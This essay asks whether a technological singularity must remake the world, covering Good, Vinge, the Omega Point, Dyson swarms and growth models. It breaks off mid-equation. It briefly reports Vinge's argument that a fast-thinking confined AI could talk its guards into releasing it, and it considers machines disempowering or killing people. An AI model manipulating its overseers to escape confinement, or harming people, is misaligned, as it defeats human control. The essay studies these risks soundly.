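# Must a Singularity Remake the World? The Omega Point, the Dyson Swarm, and Takeoffs That Leave Human Civilisation Standing

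## What a singularity could change

A technological singularity is the arrival of machine intelligence beyond human level, followed by change too fast for unaided people to direct or follow. Writers disagree about whether it would have to end or remake the human world. In many accounts it transforms everything in reach, as machines enclose the Sun in solar collectors or intelligence spreads until it fills the universe. Other writers think ordinary human life could carry on, because new technology spreads slowly or because the machines would turn inward, leave, or spare the Earth.

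AI in late 2026 is strong enough to make this a practical question. OpenAI says its recent models have transformative capabilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI-driven research could set off an avalanche of basic advances in model training "as soon as 2027". These are OpenAI's claims about its own systems. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company attributes its 2026 speed-up mainly to long-term research and spending on computing, and only partly to automation.

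### Good's explosion and Vinge's singularity

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism for a singularity. Once people have a good enough machine, they can use it to design a better one, and from then on machines take over the problems of science and technology. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture at IBM, Good already saw that the result could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

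Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good thought the main difficulty would be the first step, building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby to cost many times more, and one with that of a baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Medicine would advance dramatically from one month to the next, and the machines might push human scientists into the background. He foresaw unemployment, because cheap robots would do the work, and overpopulation, because disease would disappear. He wanted there eventually to be a single machine, controlled by the United Nations, and he guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

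In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the paper that later writers quote, Good held that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that popular versions often omit.

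Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He described four possible routes: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, computer interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain.

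Vinge's case for a break with the past is an analogy about speed. Animals adapt to problems hardly faster than natural selection works. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments faster still would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond animals. Vinge also thought nobody could hold the process back. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. He thought confining the machine would fail too, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than its guards would have years of its own time to devise helpful-sounding advice that leads to its release.

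The human era that Vinge expected to end is the one in which humans are the cleverest beings and set the direction of events. He thought humans would lose that position even in the best case, in which some become their own successors by growing into something greater and the unaltered "stay-behinds" are treated kindly. He also counted physical extinction as a possibility.

Neither Good nor Vinge derived engineering on the scale of a star from his argument. Good's 1965 paper is largely a theory of how a brain-like machine might work. Its headings cover communication, the representation of meaning, recall and assemblies of cells, but not energy or space. Vinge came a little closer. He remarked that even interplanetary empires now belong to the post-human age, and he hoped for lifetimes as long as the universe can be made to last, citing the physicists Freeman Dyson, John Barrow and Frank Tipler.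 But he did not calculate what the machines would build or what materials they would use. The ideas of an enclosed Sun and a thinking universe came from astronomy, cosmology and theology, and they need separate arguments.

### Three steps, often run together

At least three things have to happen between the creation of a clever program and the dismantling of the solar system, though people often imagine a single event.

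An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in machine intelligence that occurs when AI does the work of improving AI. It needs computers, electricity and research, and could in principle happen entirely inside existing data centres. It could also fail to start. I. J. Good considered the possibility that machines might hit a ceiling and stay "merely fantastically useful" for looking things up and similar work, though he thought this unlikely.

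An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical output, driven by machines building the machines that replace human labour. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that very smart AI is not enough to transform the world quickly, and that robot factories must also build more and better robot factories. A superintelligence, meaning a system much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, could prove theorems and design drugs for years while the world's stock of mines, roads, power stations and houses grew at an ordinary pace. OpenAI's mathematical results are intellectual progress of this kind, since they needed no new factory.

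How long such a gap would last is disputed. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that it would be short, because AI able to do cognitive work could soon do physical work as well. The machinery it needs is fairly simple to build, the article argues, and its labour would be cheap. Using US government tables of what each industry buys from the others, the article calculates that a fully automated economy would double its output roughly every year. The argument requires AI that can do the work people do, but not AI far more intelligent than people. An industrial explosion might therefore come without much of an intelligence explosion before it, so the steps need not follow the order in the popular picture.

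The third step is expansion into space, using energy and matter beyond the Earth on a far larger scale than anything on it. This step too depends on motive as much as means. *The industrial explosion* lists reasons why people would push for automated industry, including an end to hunger and disease and, for everyone, the comforts that only the very rich now have. An economy on Earth could supply all of these. The motive for expansion would come from goals that one planet cannot satisfy, such as ever more computing or growth for its own sake. A civilisation without such goals, or with laws that restrain them, might automate everything and still stay on Earth. Conversely, a machine pursuing the resources of space might send a small seed factory to an asteroid and let most of the industrial growth happen there rather than on Earth.

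The computer scientist Marcus Hutter makes a related distinction between an inward explosion, which uses a fixed amount of matter to compute better, and an outward one, which converts ever more matter into computers. Vinge's forecast requires only an inward explosion, but remaking the solar system also requires an outward one.

### How far apart the steps are

Energy gives a rough measure of the distances involved. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed to class civilisations by the power they command. In present usage a Type I civilisation uses about as much power as its planet receives from its star, a Type II civilisation uses the star's whole output, and a Type III civilisation uses the output of a galaxy. (Kardashev himself set Type I near the human energy use of his day, and later writers moved it up.) The astronomer Carl Sagan filled in the gaps with a formula, in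 which P is power in watts:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

A civilisation that uses 10¹⁶ watts rates 1, and each further whole number stands for a ten-billion-fold increase.

Three amounts of power are useful for comparison. People use roughly 600 exajoules a year, or about 2 × 10¹³ watts. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, sunlight delivers some 1,360 watts to each square metre that faces it. Multiplying this figure by the area of the Earth's disc gives the sunlight that reaches the planet, and multiplying it by the area of a sphere around the Sun with the radius of the Earth's orbit gives the Sun's total output.

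| Power | Watts | Kardashev rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human energy use | about 2 × 10¹³ | 0.73 |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.12 |
| The Sun's total output | about 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.06 |

If an industrial explosion multiplied human energy use by fifty, far more than it has ever grown within a lifetime, civilisation's Kardashev rating would still be only 0.9. Energy use would have to grow about 8,500-fold to match the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and the waste heat would make the climate dangerous for people well before then. Matching the Sun's full output would take a further factor of more than two billion. A Dyson swarm, a cloud of orbiting collectors that would capture much or all of a star's light, would therefore involve some thirteen orders of magnitude more energy than people use today. The existence of a superintelligence is not enough to conclude that such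 a swarm would be built.

The Earth catches less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, which gives hope to those who think the planet could survive a Dyson swarm.

### Five outcomes for people

Watts measure what the machines build. They leave open what becomes of people, and for that a separate scale is useful, running from the least change to the most:

1. Daily life changes little. Very capable AI exists, but homes, work and government go on much as before.
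2. The economy changes beyond recognition, and humans remain in charge of it.
3. Humans live on a habitable Earth but are no longer in charge.
4. Humans survive only as a remnant, in artificial habitats or as uploads.
5. Nobody is left.

Humans are "in charge" if their decisions can still change the course of civilisation, if necessary by stopping or redirecting the machines. Disempowerment is the lasting loss of that influence, whether or not people die, and it begins at the third outcome. An upload is a mind that runs on a computer, made by copying a person's brain in such detail that the copy thinks, remembers and behaves as the person did. Philosophers disagree on whether it would be the same person. Uploads belong with the remnant because they could survive after the Earth had become uninhabitable and nearly everything that people now mean by human life had ended.

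The first two outcomes can fit the definition of a singularity as change too fast for unaided people to direct or follow. In the first, research could race ahead in the data centres while everyday life stayed as it was. In the second, people who could not follow events unaided might still steer them with the help of machines they had reason to trust. Good's 1962 picture of a world with idle workers, conquered diseases and an oracle answerable to the United Nations is an early version of this second outcome. It depends on his proviso that the machine be docile.

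Vinge's stay-behinds belong to the third. He added that the superhuman minds might even give them "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". People who govern with the help of machines and people whom the machines humour could lead very similar lives, so it would be hard to tell from the inside which was the case. The difference would show only when humans wanted something that the machines did not, which might seldom happen in a well-managed world.

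From here on, "civilisation-preserving" refers to the first three outcomes. The third is disputed, since some hold that a humanity that is alive and comfortable but powerless has already lost its civilisation.

The scale ranks outcomes by how much of the present human world remains, not by how good they are. It has no place for Vinge's brightest hope, that humans grow into their own successors, because it follows those who stay as they are. Vinge also did not regard extinction as necessarily the worst case. He thought it might be more frightening if minds of roughly human level lived on as components of larger ones. Some of these minds would be very human-like, but so one-sidedly devoted to a task that people of his time would have put them in a mental hospital.

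How far the machines expand does not determine what happens to people. Extinction does not require a Dyson swarm. Both Good in 1959 and Vinge in 1993 could imagine an intelligence explosion leading to it while the rest of the solar system stayed untouched. Life on Earth could also physically survive inside a swarm around the Sun, as long as the builders let the planet's share of sunlight through.

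## The Omega Point

The most sweeping forecast is that intelligence must eventually absorb everything. Its best-known form is the Omega Point, a final state in which intelligence fills and unifies the universe. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, coined the name. Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, later used it for a cosmological theory. The two men gave almost opposite accounts of how the universe reaches that state.

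### Teilhard's convergence on one planet

Teilhard read the history of life as a rise in complexity and, with it, in consciousness. Single cells led to animals with nervous systems, and humans added what he called the noosphere, a layer of thought around the planet. People multiply and communicate on a globe of limited size, which presses them together. Teilhard expected this pressure to unite the noosphere in a single centre of consciousness that would finally break free of matter. He identified this centre with Christ. He thought individuals would remain distinct within it, because he believed that union makes each person more fully a person.

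Teilhard's scheme relies on two kinds of energy. Tangential energy is the kind physics measures. Radial energy is spiritual, becomes more concentrated as evolution proceeds, and is exempt from the law that usable energy runs down, so consciousness can outlast the death of the stars. The biologist Peter Medawar suggested that radial energy might simply be information. That would make the idea more precise but remove the exemption, since storing and erasing information are subject to thermodynamics. Teilhard wanted *The Phenomenon of Man* to be read "purely and simply as a scientific treatise", but he gave no way to detect the radial energy on which his conclusion depends.

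Teilhard's Omega Point needs no engineering in space. He even doubted that humanity would have come to anything if it had been free to spread over an unlimited surface. In Hutter's terms, the Omega Point is an inward explosion on an Earth full of people.

### Tipler's collapsing universe

In an interview, *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?* (Horgan, 2024), Tipler traced his version of the theory to a paper by the physicist Freeman Dyson on how life might survive for ever in a universe that never stops expanding. Tipler had wondered whether life could also survive for ever in a universe that collapses, and concluded that it would have to "engulf and gain control over the entire universe".

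In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler (2007) argues that intelligent life must expand to survive. The Sun will swell and vaporise the Earth in about six billion years, so any species determined to survive must leave its planet, and he thinks nothing will stop its expansion after that. A single probe that copies itself from asteroid material and travels at a tenth of the speed of light could lead to a probe in every star system of the galaxy within a few million years. Life needs energy, which matter stores, so he argues that a civilisation that set a final limit on its use of matter would doom itself. A galactic government could not enforce such a limit, because its orders could not travel faster than light. In the long run, he expects intelligent life to look like "a horde of locusts, devouring all matter in its domain".

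Consuming all the matter would only postpone the end. Tipler's way of avoiding it requires a closed universe, one with a finite volume but no edge, like the surface of a sphere but with one more dimension. This universe must also stop expanding and collapse in a Big Crunch. In a closed universe, the negative energy of gravity exactly balances the positive energy of matter and radiation. As the universe shrinks towards nothing, the gravitational energy falls towards minus infinity, so the positive energy must rise without limit.

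Energy is useful only where there is a difference to exploit, such as between hot and cold. A universe that collapsed evenly would heat up everywhere at once and could not power a machine, so Tipler relies on an uneven collapse. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing, gives the clearest description in *Famous Physicist Defends the Physics of OPT* (1997), a chapter of his book *The Fabric of Reality* that Tipler reposted with replies. In Deutsch's account, the universe stretches from a sphere into an ellipsoid and back, then stretches again along a different axis, each time faster and more violently. The shearing would tear atoms apart, but it would supply unlimited power to any computer that could exist in such conditions.

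The oscillations speed up so fast that infinitely many fit into the finite time before the end. A computer that took half a second over its first step, a quarter over the second, an eighth over the third and so on would likewise complete infinitely many steps within one second. Minds running on such a computer would measure their lives in thoughts, so they would never experience an end. Deutsch writes that with a microsecond to go, they would still have "all the time in the world".

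The parts of this civilisation must also keep communicating. Light has to cross the shrinking universe infinitely often, which rules out event horizons, the boundaries beyond which signals cannot pass. Without event horizons, the whole future edge of spacetime is a single point, which Tipler calls the Omega Point, using Teilhard's term.

*Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model* (2007), another of Tipler's papers, cites two earlier results that show how delicate such an ending is. Among all the possible starting states of a closed universe, those that end in a single point have measure zero, so a state picked at random would have no chance of being one of them. The collapse is also chaotic, so small errors grow quickly. Its course therefore has to be corrected continually, and Tipler assigns this task to life, which would have to adjust the gravitational field over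 the whole of space.

On this theory, intelligence must absorb the universe on a timetable to survive. According to Deutsch, it must control or abandon the Sun within about five billion years, then colonise the galaxy, the local cluster of galaxies and finally everything else. It must meet each deadline and develop the next level of technology before it uses up its resources.

In Tipler's account, ordinary people return near the end of the universe as simulations. No human body could survive the crunch, but computers of unlimited power could simulate the past so exactly that the people in it would think and feel as the originals did. The computers would need no record of who had lived, because they could simulate every possible starting state of the universe as finely as they liked, run each one forward, and search for intelligent beings. The search would find everyone who ever lived, along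 with everyone who could have lived but did not. Tipler expects the machines to move them into a more pleasant simulated world, which he identifies with heaven. *Anyone for eternity*, the London Review of Books' review of his book *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), describes the promised end as a union of infinitely many loving minds, including "the infinitely improved minds of you and me".

### From possible to inevitable

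This shows at most that a collapsing universe could end this way, but Tipler claims that ours must. Black holes slowly evaporate, and Stephen Hawking argued that a black hole's complete evaporation would destroy the information about whatever had fallen into it. That would violate unitarity, the rule in quantum mechanics that each state of a system corresponds to exactly one past and one future. Every black hole would have time to evaporate in a universe that expanded for ever, so Tipler concludes that ours must collapse before that can happen. He also argues that the collapse must end without event horizons, because they would force the universe's entropy, or disorder, down to zero, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. Since only life could steer the collapse clear of horizons, he reasons, the laws of physics require life to last until the end.

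Deutsch reached the same conclusion by a shorter argument. He started from what he calls the Turing principle, that physics allows a universal computer, one that can simulate any physically possible environment. Such a machine needs unlimited memory and an unlimited number of steps. Deutsch argued that only an omega-point universe would provide them, so ours must be one. When a sceptic objected that nobody has ever seen a computer do more than a finite amount of work, he replied that people should take their best theories seriously as explanations of reality rather than as summaries of past observations.

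Both arguments derive a fact about astronomy from a principle that physicists have tested only in much milder conditions, so astronomical evidence can also be used to test the premises. If the universe is not going to collapse, at least one premise of each argument is false.

Deutsch accepted much less of the rest. He thought Tipler's exaggerated claims had put scientists and philosophers off a valuable idea. He argued that the beings near the end would not be God as most believers understand the word, since they could neither answer today's prayers nor break the laws of physics. He considered resurrection informed speculation, because nobody can know what such beings would want. Deutsch imagined an ancient master builder who by a fluke foresees modern engineering and confidently predicts mile-high cathedrals. The builder would be wrong, because people who could build them have chosen not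 to. Tipler replied that a mile-high cathedral is still too expensive, and that somebody will build one eventually. This does not address Deutsch's point about motives.

### The universe speeds up

In 1998 astronomers studying exploding stars in distant galaxies found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The usual explanation is dark energy, which drives galaxies apart. In its simplest form, it is a constant energy of empty space, called a cosmological constant. If it stays constant, the collapse that the Omega Point requires will never happen. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) therefore counts the discovery against the theory. A closed universe would not be enough to save it. *Recollapse of the Closed Tolman Spacetimes* ties the collapse of closed universes to conditions such as pressure that is never negative, and dark energy has negative pressure.

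Accelerating expansion also separates the parts of the universe that Tipler's descendants are supposed to unify. Krauss and Starkman calculate in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that in little more than two trillion years, light from everything outside our local supercluster of galaxies will be stretched beyond detection. Any civilisation still alive would be confined to that supercluster and its finite supply of energy.

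Tipler accepts the observations. He had predicted a period of acceleration but placed it in the collapsing phase, which he described to Horgan as the worst mistake of his life. In 2007 he conceded that his whole theory would be false if the acceleration continued for ever, but he argues that life will stop it. He attributes the acceleration to the universe's excess of matter over antimatter. Turning hydrogen into helium releases only 0.7 per cent of its mass as energy, so he expects advanced civilisations to find a way to release all of it, by reversing the process that made matter in the early universe. Burning matter as fuel in this way would also remove the cause of the acceleration, and the universe would begin to contract.

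For this to work, the matter has to disappear everywhere, but in an accelerating universe our descendants could travel no further than about ten billion light-years. In 2007 Tipler inferred that other civilisations must exist beyond that range, each eliminating the matter within its own reach. In 2024, however, he told Horgan that life from a single source could engulf the whole universe. He also said that an instrument funded by the investor Peter Thiel had detected a signal that Tipler predicts in the cosmic background radiation. If other physicists confirmed the signal, it would be evidence about radiation left over from the Big Bang, but it would not show that anyone can or ever will stop the acceleration.

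Other objections do not depend on the acceleration. The astronomer Martin Rees told Tipler that he and many other physicists rejected Hawking's argument that black holes destroy information, and Hawking himself withdrew it in 2004. Tipler replies that every rival explanation of how the information escapes needs new laws of physics, while his does not. The theory also needs some form of matter or gravity that can store information at any density, and Deutsch admitted that nobody can say whether one exists without a quantum theory of gravity. The cosmologist George Ellis, reviewing Tipler's book in *Nature*, called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience". *Colonising the Galaxies*, a philosophical critique, objects that Tipler sometimes treats the theory as merely testable and sometimes as well confirmed, and quotes him as writing in the same book, "I do not even believe in the Omega Point."

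In 1997 Deutsch thought the theory deserved to prevail until experiment refuted it. By *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he accepted that dark energy had ruled it out, and he hoped that people might instead use dark energy to go on creating knowledge for ever. The astronomy is not quite settled, since a 2025 paper in *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society* argued that the expansion is already slowing and could end in a Big Crunch. If that is right, the universe could collapse as Tipler's theory requires, but the theory also requires life to fill the universe and steer it.

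### Dyson's ever slower thoughts

Dyson also believed that mind matters to cosmology. In *Time without end*, Dyson (1979) held that nobody can calculate the distant future of the universe in detail without including the effects of life and intelligence. But he would not consider a Big Crunch, which, according to Prospect's *The science of eternity*, gave him "a feeling of claustrophobia". He asked how life could last in a universe that expands and cools for ever, and found a way that needs only a finite store of energy.

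He assumed that a mind is a structure that could run on materials other than flesh, and that a colder copy of it would have the same experiences more slowly. Krauss and Starkman set out the consequences. The speed of thought is proportional to the temperature T, and the power it uses is proportional to T², so each thought uses less energy as the mind cools. But a body can radiate away waste heat only at a rate proportional to T³. Since T³ falls faster than T², a mind that kept cooling would eventually make more heat than it could shed.

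Dyson's remedy was hibernation. The creature thinks for part of the time and sleeps for the rest while its radiators go on working. Suppose that the fraction of time spent awake shrinks in proportion to T, and that T falls with time t as t⁻ᵖ, where p sets how fast the creature cools. The totals over all future time are then:

total thought ∝ ∫ t⁻²ᵖ dt, which is infinite if p ≤ 1/2

total energy ∝ ∫ t⁻³ᵖ dt, which is finite if p > 1/3

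Any p above 1/3 and up to 1/2 allows endless thought on a finite amount of energy. With p = 0.4, for example, the total amount of thought grows only as t⁰·², so the age of the universe has to grow 32-fold for each doubling. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* quotes Dyson as writing that life's pulse will slow down as the universe cools "but will never stop".

If Dyson was right, living forever does not require consuming the universe, and Tipler's argument for doing so loses its main premise. But Dyson's scheme fails if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. A universe with a cosmological constant has a minimum background temperature of the order of 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. The creature cannot cool below this without using energy for refrigeration, so the energy needed for each thought stops falling and its store eventually runs out. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*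 finds that hibernation can work while the expansion is slowing down, because the background then cools faster than the creature needs to, but that no schedule of hibernation works with a cosmological constant.

Krauss and Starkman also argue that eternal life fails in any expanding universe. A hibernating civilisation needs an alarm clock to wake it, and every alarm clock eventually breaks. A civilisation with finite material also has a finite memory, which it must erase to think anything new, and erasure uses energy. Dyson answered that this applies to digital minds, which have a finite number of states, but not to analog ones. His original paper had already proposed an analog memory, described in *Scientific Eschatology*, in which the angles between a fixed number of objects, such as stars, could record more and more as the universe expands. That dispute remains open, but it concerns a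 universe without lasting acceleration. For our universe, Krauss and Starkman put the physical limit on a civilisation's life at more than 10⁵⁰ years, and more fuel would still help it last longer.

### Kurzweil's last epoch

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, starts his account of a waking universe much closer to the present. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he divides history into six epochs. The first four are physics and chemistry, biology and DNA, brains, and technology. In the fifth, human technology merges with human intelligence in a singularity that he dates to 2045. In the sixth "the universe wakes up", as intelligence spreads outward and turns matter and energy to its own use. Like Tipler, he takes the absence of visible aliens to mean that humanity is probably alone, and he concludes that humanity's destiny is to saturate the universe with intelligence.

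Physics supports part of this. Matter can in principle carry out far more computation than brains do, and Kurzweil puts the limit trillions of times above what his singularity requires. He extrapolates the dates from his "law of accelerating returns", which projects the exponential growth of computing and other technologies into the future. The physicist Paul Davies objects that exponential growth never lasts, and the forecaster Theodore Modis argues that real growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential until it flattens. Even if Kurzweil is right about computers, the speed of light limits how quickly intelligence could spread through the universe. Our galaxy is some 100,000 light-years across, so a civilisation that set out in 2045 would need about 100,000 years to fill it. The talk of destiny is a judgement about what intelligence is for, rather than a conclusion from physics or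 extrapolation.

Kurzweil does not think people lose by this, because he expects them to merge gradually with their machines and the resulting intelligence to still represent human civilisation. This outcome is close to the one Vinge most hopes for, in which humans become their own successors, but it offers little to people who decline to merge.

### The Earth in the meantime

Tipler's theory does not predict what will happen to the Earth in the decades after a takeoff, the period in which AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The theory concerns the far end of cosmic history, and its first deadline is five billion years away. A civilisation that left the Earth alone for a million years would have used up 0.02 per cent of that time. Reaching the Omega Point is therefore compatible with human life continuing on Earth for ages, and equally with machines dismantling the planet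 this century. Teilhard's version keeps humanity on Earth but offers no more guidance about machines or the coming decades.

Tipler does not think the Earth has to survive, because he counts resurrection as preservation. When Horgan asked whether AI might destroy humanity, Tipler said that superhuman machines could exterminate people if they wished, but that he was not worried. The machines would know they could bring everyone back, so they would regard the killing as "putting us on ice until they've sorted things out". Tipler added that anyone who kills a person and can resurrect them is morally obliged to do so.

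Tipler's scenario allows for the fifth outcome on the scale, in which nobody is left, followed billions of years later by a version of the fourth, in which people exist as emulations. Whether an emulation would be the person who died is a separate question. Even if it would be, the scenario is comforting only if the universe collapses, which present evidence is against, and if machines succeed in steering the collapse and choose to honour their obligation to bring people back. The idea could also do harm, because a superintelligence that believed it would have one less reason to spare anybody, and if the universe keeps expanding, the people it killed would stay dead.

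## Growth to a Dyson swarm

Tipler's first deadline is billions of years away, but machines might enclose the Sun within a human lifetime. The case for expecting this soon after a takeoff rests on compound growth. If machines can make every part of themselves, including their power supply, they can keep doubling their numbers, and today's economy is only a few dozen doublings away from using the Sun's whole output.

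### From living space to computing

Science-fiction writers of the 1930s imagined civilisations that rebuild their planetary systems for energy, according to Scientific American's *Revisiting the Dyson Sphere*. Freeman Dyson turned the idea into an argument about where astronomers should look for aliens in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), a short report in *Science*. He reasoned that any industrial species they found would probably be millions of years older than ours, so it would have grown until it ran short of matter and energy. He estimated those limits using our own solar system.

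Population and industry that grow by 1 per cent a year increase a trillion-fold in about 3,000 years. Jupiter has more mass than any other planet, and taking it apart would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years. Its mass would make a shell two to three metres thick around the Sun at twice the Earth's distance, thick enough to hold a habitable layer and the machinery to run it. The shell would hide its star from outside view and glow in the infrared, and Dyson proposed that astronomers search for that glow.

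Dyson added that he was arguing only that this may have happened in other systems, not that it would happen in ours. *Some Thoughts on Dyson Spheres* (2016) describes a swarm of separate colonies, each in its own orbit, so the idea does not require a solid shell. In Dyson's argument, growth comes from Malthusian pressure, the tendency of a population to multiply until it reaches the limit of its resources. A species whose numbers levelled off would not face that pressure.

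Robert Bradbury gave a different reason to want a star's whole output. In late 1997 he took part in discussions of "Jupiter brains", computers the size of planets. By July 1999, according to *Robert J. Bradbury*, he had worked out a larger design, the Matrioshka brain, which is a computer made of nested Dyson swarms. The innermost swarm computes with sunlight and gives off the energy as heat. A cooler swarm further out computes with that heat, and so on until the last swarm is nearly as cold as empty space.

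Cold swarms need less energy for each computation, as Dyson's cooling minds do for each thought, but they have to be enormous. A surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so radiating the same heat at half the temperature takes sixteen times the area. An outer swarm that radiated the Sun's whole output at 30 kelvin would need a radius about 170 times that of the Earth's orbit.

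In *Matrioshka Brains* (1999), Bradbury warned readers that nobody had peer-reviewed the manuscript and that they should believe it only if they could convince themselves of its accuracy. He nonetheless thought that civilisations with nanotechnology would inevitably build Matrioshka brains, though he listed waste heat and radiation among the problems they would have to solve. He added to Dyson's case a demand for energy with no obvious limit, because a machine that values computing for its own sake could find a use for every watt, whereas people need only so much living space.

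### Taking Mercury apart

The most detailed construction plan is in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It takes its material from Mercury instead of Jupiter, and replaces Dyson's habitable shell with thin mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines and solar cells. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as the planet's orbit, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, compared with 2,000 for Dyson's shell. That is about half a millimetre of iron, and the mirrors could be far thinner.

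The change of planet makes the job millions of times cheaper in energy. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in about 80 minutes. A finished swarm could therefore supply the energy easily. The problem is to start without one, and Armstrong and Sandberg solve it by feeding the output of the first collectors into making more. They make five assumptions:

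- The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch to Mercury as useful power.
- The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface.
- A tenth of the power goes into throwing material into space, for instance with electromagnetic launchers. The rest goes into processing the material or is lost.
- Turning the material into collectors and placing them in the right orbit takes five years.
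- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first square kilometre of panels supplies three gigawatts. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury for good takes about nine megajoules. A tenth of the panels' output can therefore lift 33 kilograms a second, or about five million tonnes in five years. Half of that mass is enough for about 670 square kilometres of collector. Within three days of starting work, a collector generates as much energy as was used to make and launch it, so the main delay is the five-year wait before it starts.

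A simplified version of the model shows how much the wait matters. Suppose that each square metre of collector provides material for r new square metres a year, and that these enter service L years later. The steady growth rate g then satisfies:

g = r × e^(−gL)

With the figures above, r = 134 and L = 5, g is about 0.98 a year and the swarm doubles every eight and a half months. If collectors took ten times as much energy to make, the doubling time would rise only to about thirteen and a half months. If they took ten years to enter service instead of five, it would rise to fifteen months. Armstrong and Sandberg remark that the details are not very important, which is truer of the energy needed to make a collector than of the delay before it enters service.

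In their full calculation, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years. Because that material still needs five years of processing, most of the swarm would start work only after the planet had disappeared. They acknowledge that the crust contains less iron than the core, so the first collectors might need a different design. They also acknowledge that the growing swarm would crowd the good orbits, and that the planet's hot core would need cooling during dismantling, although its heat might help to power the work.

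A larger qualification is that the 31 years begin only once a fully automated mine and factory are running on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to reproduce anything that happens in nature, including self-replication and intelligence, and that any task people can perform can be automated. They expect self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence to arrive in "the next few millennia". A takeoff could greatly shorten the wait for that factory, which is why a calculation about the distant future matters for the coming decades.

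### Beyond the Sun

The six hours in the title are the time a finished swarm would need to generate the energy to send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. Armstrong and Sandberg base this figure on the design that needs the most energy, which uses a nuclear-fusion rocket to slow down at its destination. Two such probes, each weighing 15 tonnes and travelling at 80 per cent of the speed of light, would go to each of about 760 million galaxies.

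Almost all of each probe's mass is for slowing down a 30-gram payload, which would have to land on an asteroid and build everything else from local rock. Armstrong and Sandberg base the 30-gram figure on living things, since an acorn of about a gram can grow into an oak that runs on sunlight and produces more acorns. With a 500-tonne payload, from a cautious 1980 design, the same launch would take 11,400 years.

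The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks expansion of this kind is one of the few things people can predict about a superintelligence. He was replying to Vinge, who had written of an opaque wall across the future. In a passage that Yampolskiy (2019) quotes in *Unpredictability of AI*, Bostrom expects the superintelligence to start a "spherical colonization wave" that moves outwards at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He reasons that its values will come from the people who build it, and that for any such value, some arrangement of matter would maximise it. More matter allows more of the value, so one can predict the expansion without knowing the goal.

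The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy disagrees with part of this, arguing that nobody can foresee every decision of a mind more intelligent than their own, since anyone who could would be just as intelligent. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue knew it would try to win but could not predict its moves. But Yampolskiy also holds that sufficiently intelligent agents will pursue the same intermediate goals whatever their final ones, so his argument is compatible with Bostrom's forecast. Bostrom's weaker assumption is that the superintelligence wants as much as possible, since a mind with limited goals would have no reason to send out a wave.

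The lack of any visible alien civilisation is some evidence against the idea that expansion always follows. Armstrong and Sandberg wrote their paper to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that intelligent life seems likely to arise elsewhere, yet we have seen no sign of it. At half the speed of light, probes launched two billion years ago could have reached us from more than two and a half million galaxies. Perhaps technological civilisations are extraordinarily rare, in which case we can't infer from the empty sky what ours will do. If they are common, either something usually destroys them before they expand or they choose not to expand.

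### How fast machines could build machines

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has tried to measure how fast an automated economy could grow on Earth. His article in AI Frontiers (August 2026) uses a method that Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. An input-output table lists how much steel, electricity, machining and other inputs each industry buys to produce its output. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry needs. The latest detailed US tables describe 402 industries in 2017. Binder adds the robots and computers that would replace the workers, and asks how fast the whole system could grow if it put all its output into copying itself.

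The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how to answer such a question. In a simplified notation, the fastest steady growth rate is the largest g for which some mix of industries satisfies:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

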